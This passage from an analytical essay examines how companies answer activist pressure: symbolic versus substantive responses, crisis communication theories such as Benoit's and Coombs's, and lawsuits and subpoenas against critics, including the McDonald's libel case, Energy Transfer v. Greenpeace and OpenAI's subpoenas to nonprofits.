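They also classified each company's approach to social responsibility, comparing what it announced with results such as accident rates and pollution. On average, 42.8 percent of the companies had a substantive approach. When issues were more scattered by one standard deviation, that share was 7.7 percentage points lower the following year. For demands scattered across different groups, it was 7.5 points lower. (The paper's abstract gives these two numbers in the opposite order.)

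Companies facing scattered demands were more likely to adopt formal policies, with increases ranging from 3.4 percent for health and safety to 12.1 percent for carbon emissions. Yet they also tended to have more accidents at work, higher emissions of some air pollutants and more customer complaints. Research on decoupling would predict this gap between policy and practice, although the study cannot show that any particular company broke its own policy.

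The index has a weakness. A company that receives a single proposal always scores zero, and the average company in the sample received fewer than three. A high score may therefore partly indicate that a company attracted many proposals, perhaps because it was in trouble. The researchers list controls for the company's earlier performance, size and profitability, among others, but not for the number of proposals. They also tried to isolate cases in which activists had sent near-identical proposals to many companies at once, since a company's own record should matter less there. The estimates were similar for issues raised in this way and larger for groups that filed in this way.

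Bams and colleagues found that activists can reduce the problem by filing proposals together. In the analysis of scattered groups, joint filing was associated with a rise of 9 to 10.5 percentage points in the share of companies with a substantive approach. Joint filing did not help when the demands concerned many different issues, presumably because the company still had to deal with all of them.

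The timing of a campaign also seems to matter. Shareholders cast most of their votes before the annual meeting, so a protest on the day comes too late to change them. Fioretti, Saint-Jean and Smith (2026), in *NGO Activism*, studied about 2,500 campaigns against American companies. Campaigns launched before the meeting increased support for environmental and social proposals, and the companies' environmental and social scores improved afterwards. Campaigns on the day brought the NGO publicity and donations but had little effect on those scores.

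Experienced NGOs were more likely to campaign early, so their skill could explain some of the difference. To check this, Fioretti and colleagues used an index of transparency in the fashion industry, which comes out around the same date each year. That date falls shortly before some companies' annual meetings and long before others', for reasons unrelated to the NGO's tactics. The results were similar.

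### Why the results differ

| Study | Source of pressure | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brendel and colleagues | Accusations of misleading climate claims | Emissions | Scopes 1 and 2 down, Scope 3 up |
| García Lara and colleagues | A disaster at another company | Social and environmental ratings | Better ratings, but no significant fall in environmental concerns |
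| Santi and Torsin | Climate marches near headquarters | Reported emissions | All three scopes down |
| David, Bloom and Hillman | Shareholder proposals | Social performance | Worse performance |
| Bams and colleagues | Scattered shareholder proposals | Policies compared with results | More policies, worse results |
| Fioretti and colleagues | NGO campaigns before or on the day of the annual meeting | Environmental and social scores | Better scores after early campaigns |

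Differences in how specific the demands were can explain why these findings seem to conflict. An NGO that accuses a company of lying about its emissions names a fault, so the company knows what would answer the criticism. A disaster at a competitor creates a general expectation that the industry should do better, which a company can meet in many ways, some of them cheap. The study by Bams and colleagues is consistent with this explanation, since a company facing one clear demand is more likely to act on it than a company facing six. The climate strikes are an exception, because they were large and visible but asked nothing specific of nearby companies.

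The cost of changing helps explain that exception. The companies that responded to the strikes were mostly in cleaner industries, where emissions are low enough that better heating or lighting can reduce them noticeably. Santi and Torsin found no sign that the reductions hurt profits. A steelmaker would have to rebuild its furnaces to make a comparable cut. In the disaster study, where substantive change meant altering dangerous operations, the companies that changed had lower margins as a result. Activists may therefore get the quickest results from companies whose conduct does the least harm.

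Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Suppose a chemical company sets a climate target, appoints more women to its board and sells a polluting plant to a supplier. Its ratings improve and its Scope 1 emissions fall, but the plant pollutes as before and the company's Scope 3 emissions may rise. One study could record this as a success, another as symbolism, and a third as moving the problem elsewhere. Ratings are particularly hard to interpret because, in many of them, a plan raises the score in the same way as a result.

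Self-reported data are a further problem. Reporting was largely voluntary in the United States during the period that Santi and Torsin studied, and companies often revise old figures. The retailer Target first reported its 2019 Scope 3 emissions as 55.8 million tonnes and later revised the figure to 49.8 million, 11 percent lower. Brendel and colleagues' data mix reported figures with a data vendor's estimates, and the estimates of Scope 1 emissions were about 76 percent higher than the reported figures, other things being equal. Their model adjusts for this difference, but its size shows how much emissions figures can depend on who produces them.

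Scope 3 emissions are the clearest example. They rose by about 25 percent after the accusations and fell by about 50 percent after the climate strikes. (Santi and Torsin give the fall as 68.8 percent, but their coefficient of −0.688 is on a logarithmic scale.) Companies are unlikely to have halved their suppliers' and customers' emissions in response to the strikes, and Santi and Torsin themselves suspect changes in reporting. The evidence on Scopes 1 and 2 is firmer, because companies can calculate those emissions from their fuel and electricity bills.

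The studies find that some companies do change their conduct under pressure, especially when the demand is clear and the change is cheap. But companies often improve something other than the conduct that drew the complaint, and researchers who measure only a company's own emissions can miss pollution it has shifted to others.

### Can talk bind a company later?

All of these studies treat talk and change as alternatives, but Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) argued in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* that talk can be an early stage of change. In their view, it isn't necessarily bad for a company to announce ideals it doesn't yet live up to. Announcing an aim gives employees a reason to work towards it and outsiders a standard by which to judge the company. If critics allowed companies to mention only what they had already achieved, companies would have less reason to set difficult goals.

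In *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?*, Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012) studied the Equator Principles, voluntary standards that commit banks to consider the environment when they finance large projects such as dams and pipelines. They described how banks that had signed up partly for appearances could be drawn into taking the standards more seriously.

Activists use such promises against companies. The tuna campaigners chose Heinz's chief executive as their target after reading his views on social responsibility. In about 14 percent of the allegations that Brendel and colleagues collected, the NGO accused a company of breaking its own public promise, for instance by financing a coal-fired power station after pledging to reach net-zero emissions.

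However, a promise can also help a company delay. The managers who set a target for 2050 will have retired long before it falls due, and in the meantime the target may satisfy people who would otherwise demand action. Critics similarly object that polluters can put off changing their own operations by buying carbon offsets, which pay for reductions elsewhere, such as by planting trees. García Lara and colleagues mention this objection but consider it debatable. They also found that symbolic companies kept their sustainable investors, which makes the worry more serious because those companies had less reason to go further.

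A company can also close the gap between words and conduct by changing the words. In 2023 the NGO Climate Action challenged TotalEnergies over its advertising of "climate-neutral" heating oil, and the company revised the advertising. The revision addressed the misleading claim the NGO had complained about but did not require any change to the oil.

*Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (Winkler, Etter and Castelló, 2020) argues that a company's talk is more likely to lead to change if employees and critics can dispute it openly, and less likely if the company mainly persuades itself. This seems right, and it suggests that a promise with a date and a number is more likely to change conduct than a statement of values, because it is easier to dispute.

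There is little direct evidence on whether promises lead to change. The climate strikes allow a small test because some nearby companies had set emission targets before 2019 and others had not. Companies with targets should have responded more strongly if promises commit companies to act, and less strongly if promises mainly substitute for action. Both groups cut their Scope 1 emissions by similar amounts. The companies without targets cut Scope 2 somewhat more, while those with targets accounted for most of the fall in Scope 3, the least reliable of the three measures.

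The results of Bams and colleagues look worse for aspirational talk, since companies adopted more policies while their conduct got worse. But they looked at companies only a year after the proposals, and a promise might take a decade to have an effect. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen set no deadline by which talk should lead to action. That makes their argument hard to refute, and a company that never intended to change can use the same defence as one that is slowly changing.

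## How do companies answer the accusation itself?

The press releases that companies issued after boycotts never mentioned the boycott. When a company does address the charge, it can deny the act, excuse it, justify it or apologise for it. Scholars call such statements accounts, which differ in whether the company admits the act and whether it admits that the act was wrong.

Suppose activists accuse a clothing company of letting a supplier lock the night shift inside its factory.

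| Account | Admits the act? | Admits that it was wrong? | What the company might say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | No | The question doesn't arise | "No factory that sews for us locks its doors at night." |
| Excuse | In part | Yes | "Locking those doors was wrong, but the supplier hid it from our inspectors." |
| Justification | Yes | No | "We agreed to the locks because thieves had twice attacked the night shift." |
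| Apology | Yes | Yes | "We let the supplier lock the doors. That was wrong, and we are sorry." |

A company that makes an excuse admits the act only in part, accepting that it happened but not that the company was to blame. Any of the four statements could be true, depending on the facts, but all of them, even the apology, are symbolic replies until someone removes the locks from the doors. The company could also remove the locks while still insisting that they had been justified.

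### Image repair theory

The communication scholar William Benoit built a longer list of replies from the same two questions. Benoit (1997) argues in *Image Repair Discourse and Crisis Communication* that an attack damages a company's image only if the audience believes both that the company is responsible for an act and that the act is offensive. Responsibility extends to acts that a company ordered, encouraged or merely permitted, so the clothing company can't clear itself by pointing out that it owns no factories.

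Benoit sorts the replies into five strategies.

| Strategy | What the company argues | Example from Benoit |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | It didn't do it, or somebody else did | Coca-Cola rejected Pepsi's charge that its other customers were subsidising McDonald's |
| Evading responsibility | Someone provoked it, it lacked information or control, it had an accident, or it meant well | Sears, accused of selling unneeded car repairs, called the mistakes "inadvertent" |
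| Reducing offensiveness | The act was less bad than it seems, or other things outweigh it | Sears also described the repairs as preventive maintenance |
| Corrective action | It will repair the damage or prevent a repeat | AT&T promised to spend billions on reliability after its long-distance service in New York broke down |
| Mortification | It did wrong and asks forgiveness | AT&T's chairman apologised to everyone the breakdown had affected |

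Evading responsibility corresponds to the excuse, reducing offensiveness includes the justification, and mortification is the apology. Corrective action has no equivalent among the four accounts because it concerns what the company will do, which is still only a promise when the company announces it.

Companies can combine strategies, but the strategies have to be consistent with each other. Sears's two replies are consistent only if some of the repairs were mistakes and others were maintenance. The replies also have to match the facts. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska, the state had collected tens of thousands of dead seabirds by 19 May 1989, but an Exxon official told National Public Radio that the company had counted 300. Exxon's chairman also said that the company had moved "swiftly and competently" to limit the damage, but newspaper reports contradicted this. Benoit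 suspects that such statements made people doubt Exxon's other arguments too.

One of Benoit's ways of reducing offensiveness is bolstering, in which a company describes its good qualities or past good deeds to offset the bad feeling about the act. Prosocial claims made after an attack are bolstering, and Ham and Kim (2019), in *The Role of CSR in Crises*, classify CSR messages during a crisis the same way. The category is slightly odd, because a scholarship fund gives people a separate reason to like the company without making locked doors any less offensive. Bolstering therefore answers neither of the two questions, and a company can use it without admitting or disputing anything.

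### Matching the reply to the blame

Benoit's theory describes what a company can say. *Repairing an organization's image in times of crises* points out that the theory doesn't specify which strategy to use when. Timothy Coombs, another communication scholar, tried to settle this with situational crisis communication theory. He started from attribution theory, a psychological account of how people explain events. When something bad happens unexpectedly, people look for a cause, and if they decide that a company was to blame, they become angry with it. Coombs concluded that the more the public blames a company, the more responsibility it should accept in its reply.

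Coombs, in *Crisis Management and Communications*, divides crises into three types by how much people tend to blame the organisation. He adds two circumstances that make matters worse, a history of similar crises and a bad reputation. The theory also sorts replies into four groups:

- **Deny:** the company says that there is no crisis, blames someone else or attacks the accuser.
- **Diminish:** it offers an excuse or a justification.
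- **Rebuild:** it compensates the victims or apologises.
- **Bolster:** it recalls its past good works, praises the people affected or presents itself as a victim too.

| Type of crisis | Typical cases | Recommended reply | Reply if the company has a bad record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim (very little blame) | Earthquake, product tampering, false rumour | Safety information and sympathy, plus denial for a rumour | Diminish |
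| Accidental (low blame) | Equipment failure, faulty product caused by a technical error | Diminish | Rebuild |
| Preventable (strong blame) | Human error, breaking the law, knowingly putting people at risk | Rebuild | Rebuild |

In any type of crisis that has victims, a company should tell them how to stay safe and offer them sympathy before it thinks about its reputation.

An apology is not always the safest choice. Apologies and compensation are expensive, and in early experiments, a full apology for an accident protected a company's reputation no better than an excuse combined with sympathy. An unexpectedly generous reply can even lead people to suspect that the accident was worse than they had thought.

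The theory treats bolstering as a supplement to any of the other replies, but companies under activist attack may often use it alone. Brendel and colleagues found that companies seldom answer NGOs' accusations in the press, so a press release about literacy would usually appear without any reply to the accusation.

### Paracrises

Coombs's theory fits fires and faulty products better than it fits boycotts. It covers activist attacks under "challenges", which are claims that an organisation is behaving inappropriately. Coombs places these in the accidental group, where the organisation bears little blame, and says it may deny the claim or attack the accuser. But knowingly putting people at risk belongs in the preventable group, which calls for compensation or an apology.

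The same event can belong in both groups. The clothing company would call the complaint about locked doors a challenge, while the activists would call the locked doors a misdeed. If managers have to know who is right before they can classify the crisis, the theory cannot help them much, because the two sides are arguing about who is right. Coombs could answer that managers only need to know how much the public blames the company. But early in a campaign most of the public has not heard of the matter, and the company's reply may influence how much people blame it.

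In *The paracrisis*, Coombs and Holladay (2012) introduced a better category, the paracrisis, which looks like a crisis and requires a response but doesn't disrupt operations or justify calling in the crisis team. Typically, critics publicly accuse a company of irresponsible conduct, often on social media, and managers have to deal with the accusation in public view. The term also covers blunders. On 4 July 2014, the clothing company American Apparel posted a picture of the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, mistaking it for fireworks. A company that makes this kind of mistake only has to admit it and promise not to repeat it.

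A challenge is harder to answer because the company may reasonably think it has done nothing wrong. Coombs, in *State of Crisis Communication*, notes that challenges usually concern moral issues on which people disagree. When critics demanded that the biscuit maker Honey Maid withdraw an advertisement featuring same-sex couples, the company defended it. The fashion chain H&M, by contrast, agreed to remove certain hazardous chemicals from its supply chain. Both decisions are defensible, but the Institute for Public Relations suggests that hardly any manager would defend actions that caused an explosion.

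Researchers have since proposed six replies to a paracrisis. A company can ignore the charge (refusal), argue that its conduct is responsible (refutation) or try to stop the charge from spreading, for example with a lawsuit (repression). It can also acknowledge the concern without acting on it (recognition), make some of the changes critics want (revision) or work with them to meet their demands (reform). This list suits activist attacks better than the older one because it separates agreeing with critics from doing what they ask. It is still mainly descriptive. Chen and Holladay (2023), in *Identifying and responding to social media risks*, connected kinds of paracrisis with the replies organisations give, but did not show which replies work.

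Coombs also lists signs that a challenge is becoming dangerous: newspapers begin reporting it, negative comments keep increasing, it spreads to other platforms, or the challengers have forced other companies to change before. He calls these only rough markers. They all measure how powerful the activists are, not whether the charge is true. A company that relied on them would give in to an experienced group with a weak case and ignore an unknown one with a strong case.

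A company's past talk of responsibility can make a challenge more damaging. Coombs and Holladay (2015) argue in *CSR as Crisis Risk* that as companies rest more of their reputation on CSR, critics gain more by showing that a company's current practices are irresponsible. This complicates the advice to bolster, since each good work a company publicises adds to the image its critics can attack.

### The California cattle industry

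In 1994, the management scholar Kimberly Elsbach examined how spokespersons for California's cattle industry explained controversial events. In the first of three studies, she found that each account combined an acknowledgement or a denial with a reference to either institutional or technical features of the business. Institutional features are practices that people widely accept as proper, and technical features concern how well the business does its work. In the other two studies, she examined how well the different combinations protected the industry's legitimacy.

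The clothing company's possible replies illustrate the four combinations:

| | Institutional content | Technical content |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | "One supplier did lock its doors. Independent inspectors visit every factory under the industry's safety code." | "One supplier did lock its doors. Our factories produce more shirts per hour than any others in the region." |
| Denial | "Nobody locked any doors. Independent inspectors visit every factory." | "Nobody locked any doors. Our factories produce more shirts per hour than any others in the region." |

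Elsbach found that acknowledgements worked better than denials and that institutional content worked better than technical content. Accounts that combined an acknowledgement with institutional content worked better than accounts with only one of the two. The results seemed to depend on how the audience saw the controversy, how much it knew about the subject and what kind of answer it expected.

Elsbach's finding suggests that companies lose credibility by disputing that something happened at all. It does not show that they should confess to wrongdoing, because a company can acknowledge an act and justify it instead of apologizing ("we did it, and here is why").

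It is less comforting that institutional content works, though this fits Meyer and Rowan's account of formal structures. An audience told about independent inspectors may feel reassured without asking whether the inspectors ever visit at night, when the doors are locked. A company can therefore give the most persuasive kind of account even when its practice is far from its policy.

### How much does the wording matter?

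*Effects of attributed responsibility and response strategies on organizational reputation* (Ma and Zhan, 2016) combined 35 investigations of Coombs's theory from 24 studies. The more people blamed an organisation, the worse they thought of it, with an average correlation of −0.54. Giving the reply the theory recommends was more weakly correlated with a better reputation, at an average of 0.23.

Page (2018), in *Measuring a World in Crisis*, tested the matching rule in one experiment. About 1,000 people recruited online read about a potentially deadly fire in a building. Page created 32 versions by varying five things, including whether the crisis was a rumour or a misdeed and whether the organisation denied it or tried to rebuild its reputation. According to the theory, denial suits a rumour and rebuilding suits a misdeed. Matching the reply to the crisis this way explained about half a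 percent of the variation in reputation.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that it accounts for, which puts the results on the same scale.

| Study | Relationship with reputation | Effect size | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Zhan | Blame | r = −0.54 | 29% |
| Ma and Zhan | Recommended reply | r = 0.23 | 5% |
| Page | Recommended reply | η² = 0.005 | 0.5% |

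An effect that explains a small share of the variation in ratings can still matter. If half of the participants read a matched reply and half a mismatched one, a correlation of 0.23 means the two groups' average ratings differ by nearly half a standard deviation. On a seven-point scale with a typical standard deviation of about one point, the matched reply would raise the average rating by almost half a point. In Page's experiment, the increase would be about a seventh of a point.

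Page also reports that messages about reputation had a very strong effect overall, with a coefficient of 0.814 in a statistical model based on rating scales. People who already like an organisation probably rate its statements more generously, so I would not read the coefficient as a measure of how much better wording helps. The correlation of −0.54 for blame may have a similar weakness, because people who dislike a company may be quicker to blame it.

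The studies also disagree about denial. *Meta-research on crisis communication* (Elgueta-Ruiz, Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by Arendt and colleagues (2017) of 110 articles published over 30 years. Denial was the most common strategy in those articles and the least successful. Corrective action was the third most common and the most successful, particularly in combination with another strategy. The review was qualitative, so it gives no average effect size to compare with Ma and Zhan's. *No Excuses* similarly favours apology and corrective action over attempts to justify an act, play it down or deflect the blame.

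Some experiments have found that denial protects a reputation better than an apology. Coombs thinks those experiments offer a false choice, because a company that is responsible cannot honestly deny it. Denial works if people believe it, since people don't blame a company they think had no part in the crisis. But if evidence then connects the company to the crisis even slightly, the denial makes the damage worse.

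This probably explains much of the disagreement. Participants in an experiment usually read a short story and fill in a questionnaire, and no evidence emerges later to contradict the company's denial. Published case studies may have the opposite bias, because scholars like to write about famous disasters, in which the truth often came out, while a denial that ends a controversy on the first day leaves little to write about. Companies that can fix a problem quickly may also be in less trouble to begin with, which would make corrective action look more effective than it is.

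Coombs gives inconsistent advice on when a company under activist attack should deny the charge. *Crisis Management and Communications* allows denial for rumours and challenges, but *State of Crisis Communication* reserves it for misinformation and advises against it whenever responsibility is unclear. The narrower rule seems wiser, because a company accused of tolerating bad conditions at a distant supplier may not yet know the facts. By contrast, when a rumour spread that Febreze, a household odour remover, was dangerous to dogs and cats, Procter & Gamble could publish testimony from outside experts.

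Ma and Zhan also found that the benefit of a matched reply varied with the sample, the crisis described and the way researchers measured reputation. A review by Xu (2020), summarised by Elgueta-Ruiz and colleagues, found that people blamed an organisation less when crisis messages appeared on social media rather than in traditional media. The reduction was larger among students than among other people, and larger for invented organisations than for real ones. Xu's review compared media rather than replies, but the choice of participants and organisations could easily affect tests of Coombs's theory too. People know only what researchers tell them about an invented company, whereas they may have bought from a real one for years.

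Most of these experiments measure what people think of a company or say they would buy. King's work on boycotts gives reason to doubt that such answers predict sales. The experiments also leave out the activists, who can respond to the company's reply. Success in these studies means a better reputation, so a false excuse would count as a success if people believed it. In *Reflections on a meta-analysis*, Coombs accepts that the theory has limits and that other approaches sometimes give better advice.

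Timing may matter more than wording. In an experiment that Coombs cites, the kind of reply made no difference to an organisation's reputation if the organisation had disclosed the crisis itself. The recommended replies helped only when someone else had disclosed it first. By the time of a boycott, the activists have already made their accusation, so the company has usually lost the chance to disclose the problem first.

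### Lawyers and communication advisers

Benoit advises a company that is at fault to admit it immediately, because this is right and because a false denial can ruin its credibility. A lawyer may advise the same company to admit nothing, since victims could use an apology against it in court. Benoit recognises this conflict and says the company has to decide whether its image or the lawsuit matters more.

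The two kinds of adviser are thinking of different audiences. A customer who reads "we let the supplier lock the doors" may respect the company's honesty, but a lawyer for an injured worker will treat the same words as evidence. The company can't solve this by telling each audience something different, because each can read what it told the other.

Expressing sympathy without admitting fault is a partial solution. A company can say "We are deeply sorry for what these workers went through" without saying who locked the doors. Lawyers may still try to present this as an admission, but Coombs notes that several American states, including California, Massachusetts and Florida, have laws against using expressions of concern as evidence in this way. He also cites a 1999 study of legal cases by J. R. Cohen, who found that early expressions of concern reduced the number and size of claims. Companies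 with little to hide may have been more willing to express concern, which could explain some of the difference. Sympathy is also becoming routine, so a company may gain little by offering it and still suffer if it doesn't.

The lawyers' objection is strongest when someone has been injured and could sue, but many activist attacks concern legal conduct. For example, American law let the tuna fleet kill some dolphins, so StarKist's main risk in conceding was commercial.

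A company can also change its conduct without admitting fault. After someone poisoned capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, its maker denied responsibility for the deaths, and Benoit judges that the denial succeeded. The company still introduced tamper-resistant packaging, and after a second poisoning it stopped selling capsules. StarKist likewise promised what the activists wanted without admitting that its earlier purchases had been wrong.

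## When does a company attack its accusers?

A company can attack its accusers when it can't disprove an accusation and doesn't want to concede it. It can also attack them when the accusation is false, which is easier to justify. Few companies sue. Brendel and colleagues found only one defamation suit among the 1,212 NGO allegations they collected. That figure understates how much companies use the law, because a group that gets a lawyer's letter may drop its accusation before publishing it, and the accusation is then never counted.

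### Rebutting a charge and discrediting a person

Suppose again that activists accuse a clothing company of letting a supplier lock night-shift workers in. The company can rebut the charge by publishing records showing that the doors were open, or try to discredit the activists by saying that a rival pays them. The charge may be true even if a rival does pay them. Their funding matters much more when the public has to take their word for something, such as the testimony of a worker they won't name, than when they have filmed the locked doors.

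OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has done both. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked California's attorney general to protect the company's charitable assets during its planned restructuring. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accuses the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" but praises their work. The company is harsher about Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competitor. On a web page about him, it attributes his lawsuits to "jealousy" and regret at having left. Musk is not an activist, but the same objection applies, because he could be jealous and still be right about what a charity owes the public.

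### From open letters to court

The mildest tactic is to dispute the facts or change the subject without attacking the accuser's character. Balsiger describes how biotechnology companies paid for studies of their products' benefits and safety. When Greenpeace attacked Canadian logging, the industry replied that restrictions would lead to job losses, and it won over workers and their unions.

When campaigners accused French clothing retailers of selling sweatshop goods, the retailers set up their own monitoring scheme. They also ran a media campaign with an open letter questioning the campaigners' legitimacy.

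A company can also pay for competition. Some American companies hire agencies that recruit citizens to their side and supply them with leaflets, while the company stays out of sight. Mining companies have funded moderate local groups in the hope of marginalising radical ones. (The moderates may sincerely prefer a new hospital to a closed mine, so the money does not prove that they are puppets.)

Companies also use legal threats, and Balsiger notes that a threat alone often makes activists back away. Nike and Coca-Cola have taken activists to court for tampering with the companies' logos. Agricultural companies have pressed legislators in many American states to make it a crime to secretly film animal abuse on farms, which leaves prosecution to the state.

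### How a lawsuit can silence a critic who is right

If a company sued a group with a yearly income of $75,000 over a true accusation, a proper defence might cost the group $200,000. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, so the group would spend that much even if it won, and more if it lost. If it withdrew the accusation and apologised, it might pay nothing, so the strength of its evidence would hardly affect its choice.

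A case can last for years, which adds to the pressure by taking up the time of people who would otherwise be campaigning. Disclosure adds to it too, because each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a campaign group's files may name its donors or its informants inside the company.

Critics call such cases SLAPPs, or "strategic lawsuits against public participation". George Pring and Penelope Canan of the University of Denver coined the term in the 1980s. It implies that the company sued to discourage people from speaking out, and companies usually reject it.

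Many American states have anti-SLAPP laws. Under California's, which dates from 1992, the defendant can ask the court at the outset to strike out a claim that arises from speech on a public issue. The company must then show enough evidence that it could win. The exchange of documents normally stops until the court decides, and if the company fails, it pays the defendant's legal fees. This removes most of the $200,000 cost of a defence, but only where such a law applies.

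In 2024 the European Union adopted a directive against abusive lawsuits, which member states had to apply by 7 May 2026. Courts must be able to dismiss manifestly unfounded claims early, make the claimant deposit money for the defendant's costs, and penalise abusive suits. The directive covers only civil cases with a cross-border element, so a French campaigner sued in France by a French company over a purely French matter is protected only if French law goes further. If a group based in a member state faces an abusive suit outside the EU, it can sue in that member state for the harm done, and courts in member states must refuse to enforce the foreign judgment.

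### McDonald's and London Greenpeace

In 1986 London Greenpeace, a small group unconnected to Greenpeace International, began distributing a leaflet that accused McDonald's of destroying rainforests, selling unhealthy food, exploiting children through advertising, mistreating animals and underpaying its staff. McDonald's sent private investigators to the group's meetings and in 1990 sued five people for libel. Three apologised, but Helen Steel, a part-time bar worker, and David Morris, an unemployed former postman, refused.

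McDonald's said that the leaflet was false and that it was entitled to protect its reputation. It also told the public that Steel and Morris had known the leaflet was untrue, and the two countersued over that claim. English law required Steel and Morris to prove the leaflet's factual claims, and legal aid did not cover libel, so they mostly represented themselves. The trial ran from 1994 to 1996 and took 313 days in court, longer than any other in English history.

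Both sides could claim to have won. In 1997 the judge ruled that several of the most serious charges were false, including those about rainforests and hunger in poor countries, and awarded McDonald's £60,000. But he also found that the company exploited children in its advertising, was responsible for cruelty to some animals and paid low wages. The countersuit failed, though the judge did not accept that the pair had lied. The Court of Appeal reduced the damages to £40,000, which McDonald's never collected. In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the United Kingdom had violated the pair's rights to a fair trial and to free expression, partly because it had left them without legal aid against such a large company.

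The company had good grounds for disputing parts of the leaflet, and its writs silenced three of the five people who received them. But the other two fought the case, which brought several years of news coverage to a leaflet that few people had read. The judgment also confirmed some of the leaflet's claims.

### Energy Transfer and Greenpeace

Energy Transfer has so far been much more successful in court. It developed the Dakota Access Pipeline, which carries oil under the Missouri River near the Standing Rock Sioux reservation. Thousands of people protested there in 2016 and early 2017. The company sued Greenpeace in federal court in August 2017, after oil had begun to flow, and a judge dismissed the case in 2019. Within days the company sued again in state court in North Dakota, which had no anti-SLAPP law.

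Energy Transfer argued that Greenpeace had trained and paid protesters, and had defamed the company by saying, among other things, that it had deliberately desecrated burial grounds. The company said the case was about unlawful conduct, not free speech. Greenpeace replied that Indigenous people had led the protests and that it had played only a small part. It called the case a SLAPP meant to silence it and weaken the wider climate movement, according to the Energy Transfer v. Greenpeace Trial Monitoring Committee, a group of lawyers who watched the trial for due process violations.

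On 19 March 2025 the jury awarded Energy Transfer more than $660 million, which the judge, James Gion, later reduced to $345 million. On 2 November 2026 he refused a new trial (KFGO, *Judge denies Greenpeace request for new Dakota Access Pipeline trial*, 2026), rejecting Greenpeace's argument that jurors were biased (Bismarck Source, *Judge Refuses Second Trial in $345 Million Dakota Access Pipeline Lawsuit*, 2026). The case can now go to the North Dakota Supreme Court. Greenpeace (2026) called the trial "error-filled" and said that it would appeal.

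Amsterdam-based Greenpeace International has sued Energy Transfer in the Netherlands, relying partly on the EU directive. *Greenpeace's Dutch Anti-SLAPP Case Against Oil Pipeline Giant Advances* (Drugmand, 2026) reported that the case was moving forward in June 2026, but that the American judgment could still affect it. The Dutch court might therefore rule that Energy Transfer's American lawsuit was abusive, even though an American jury found it justified.

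Unless the appeal succeeds, the verdict makes it hard to call the claims baseless. But even a well-founded suit can frighten other critics. Energy Transfer's chairman, Kelcy Warren, said in a 2017 television interview that his main aim was to send a message rather than to collect money. He meant that unlawful protest would not be tolerated, but a group deciding whether to join the next protest can't always know what other protesters will do or what a jury will make it pay for.

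Greenpeace says the tactic has failed. In *Energy Transfer's SLAPP*, an article for Greenpeace International, Bigda claims that the retaliation has strengthened collective resistance and changed standards for financing fossil fuels. But Greenpeace depends on its supporters and would probably say this whether or not it was true, and any groups deterred by a $345 million judgment are unlikely to say so publicly.

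### OpenAI's subpoenas

A company can burden its critics in some of the same ways without suing them. A party to an American lawsuit can send outsiders a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony. Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had broken its commitment to remain a nonprofit. In August 2025, OpenAI began sending subpoenas to nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring. By 20 October, at least seven nonprofits had said publicly that they had received one, according to Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*.

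One recipient was Encode, which had three full-time employees. It had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and had worked on SB 53, a California law that requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety rules and report serious incidents. A sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to the home of its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Another recipient was the Midas Project, whose only employee, Tyler Johnston, had organised an open letter with more than 10,000 signatures asking OpenAI to be transparent about the restructuring.

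Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas on X. He said that Encode had taken Musk's side without fully disclosing who funded it, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind the group. He called subpoenas a routine step in litigation. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, reports that Calvin denied that Musk funded Encode and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

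Kwon published the nine requests to Encode, which the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, a hostile commentary, reproduces in full. Several fit his explanation:

- documents about any part that Musk had played in founding Encode
- documents about any donations from him
- communications with him about OpenAI or the lawsuit.

Others went well beyond Musk:

- the name of every funder, with amounts and dates
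- all documents about OpenAI's governance
- all documents about SB 53 or its possible effect on OpenAI.

Kwon said that lawyers normally start with broad wording and then negotiate it down. That is often true, but a group of three people needs a lawyer to negotiate. The request about SB 53 is the hardest to justify, because the questions about donations and contacts would already have revealed any link to Musk. Kwon denied that OpenAI had opposed the bill and said the company had only suggested ways to harmonise it with other standards. OpenAI had suggested, for example, that California treat a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency. Calvin thought this could have exempted OpenAI from key requirements.

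The case against the Midas Project was mostly about timing. Kwon listed it among groups that were "suddenly newly formed" after Musk sued. Johnston replied that it was 19 months old and had never taken Musk's money, Futurism reports. He said this in October 2025, which puts the group's founding in March 2024, just after Musk's first lawsuit, so its age is consistent with Kwon's claim. But many groups started work on AI around then, and the Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year. OpenAI had more reason to ask about ties to Musk at the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit to which he had given $10 million in 2015.

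OpenAI seems to have obtained little from Encode and the Midas Project. Encode refused to hand over any documents, and Calvin says OpenAI never replied to Encode's objection. Johnston avoided producing everything OpenAI had asked for. In August a magistrate judge blocked further inquiries into Musk's $97.4 billion offer for OpenAI and any involvement by Meta (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). The judge had remarked on the scope of OpenAI's requests, though the ruling was not specifically about the nonprofits.

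The dispute still burdened the nonprofits. Calvin told Field that free legal help had saved Encode thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Every insurer that Johnston approached refused to cover the Midas Project, at least one because of the dispute. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the groups' legal fees. Anti-SLAPP laws would have helped little, because they let a court throw out a claim and OpenAI had made no claim against the nonprofits.

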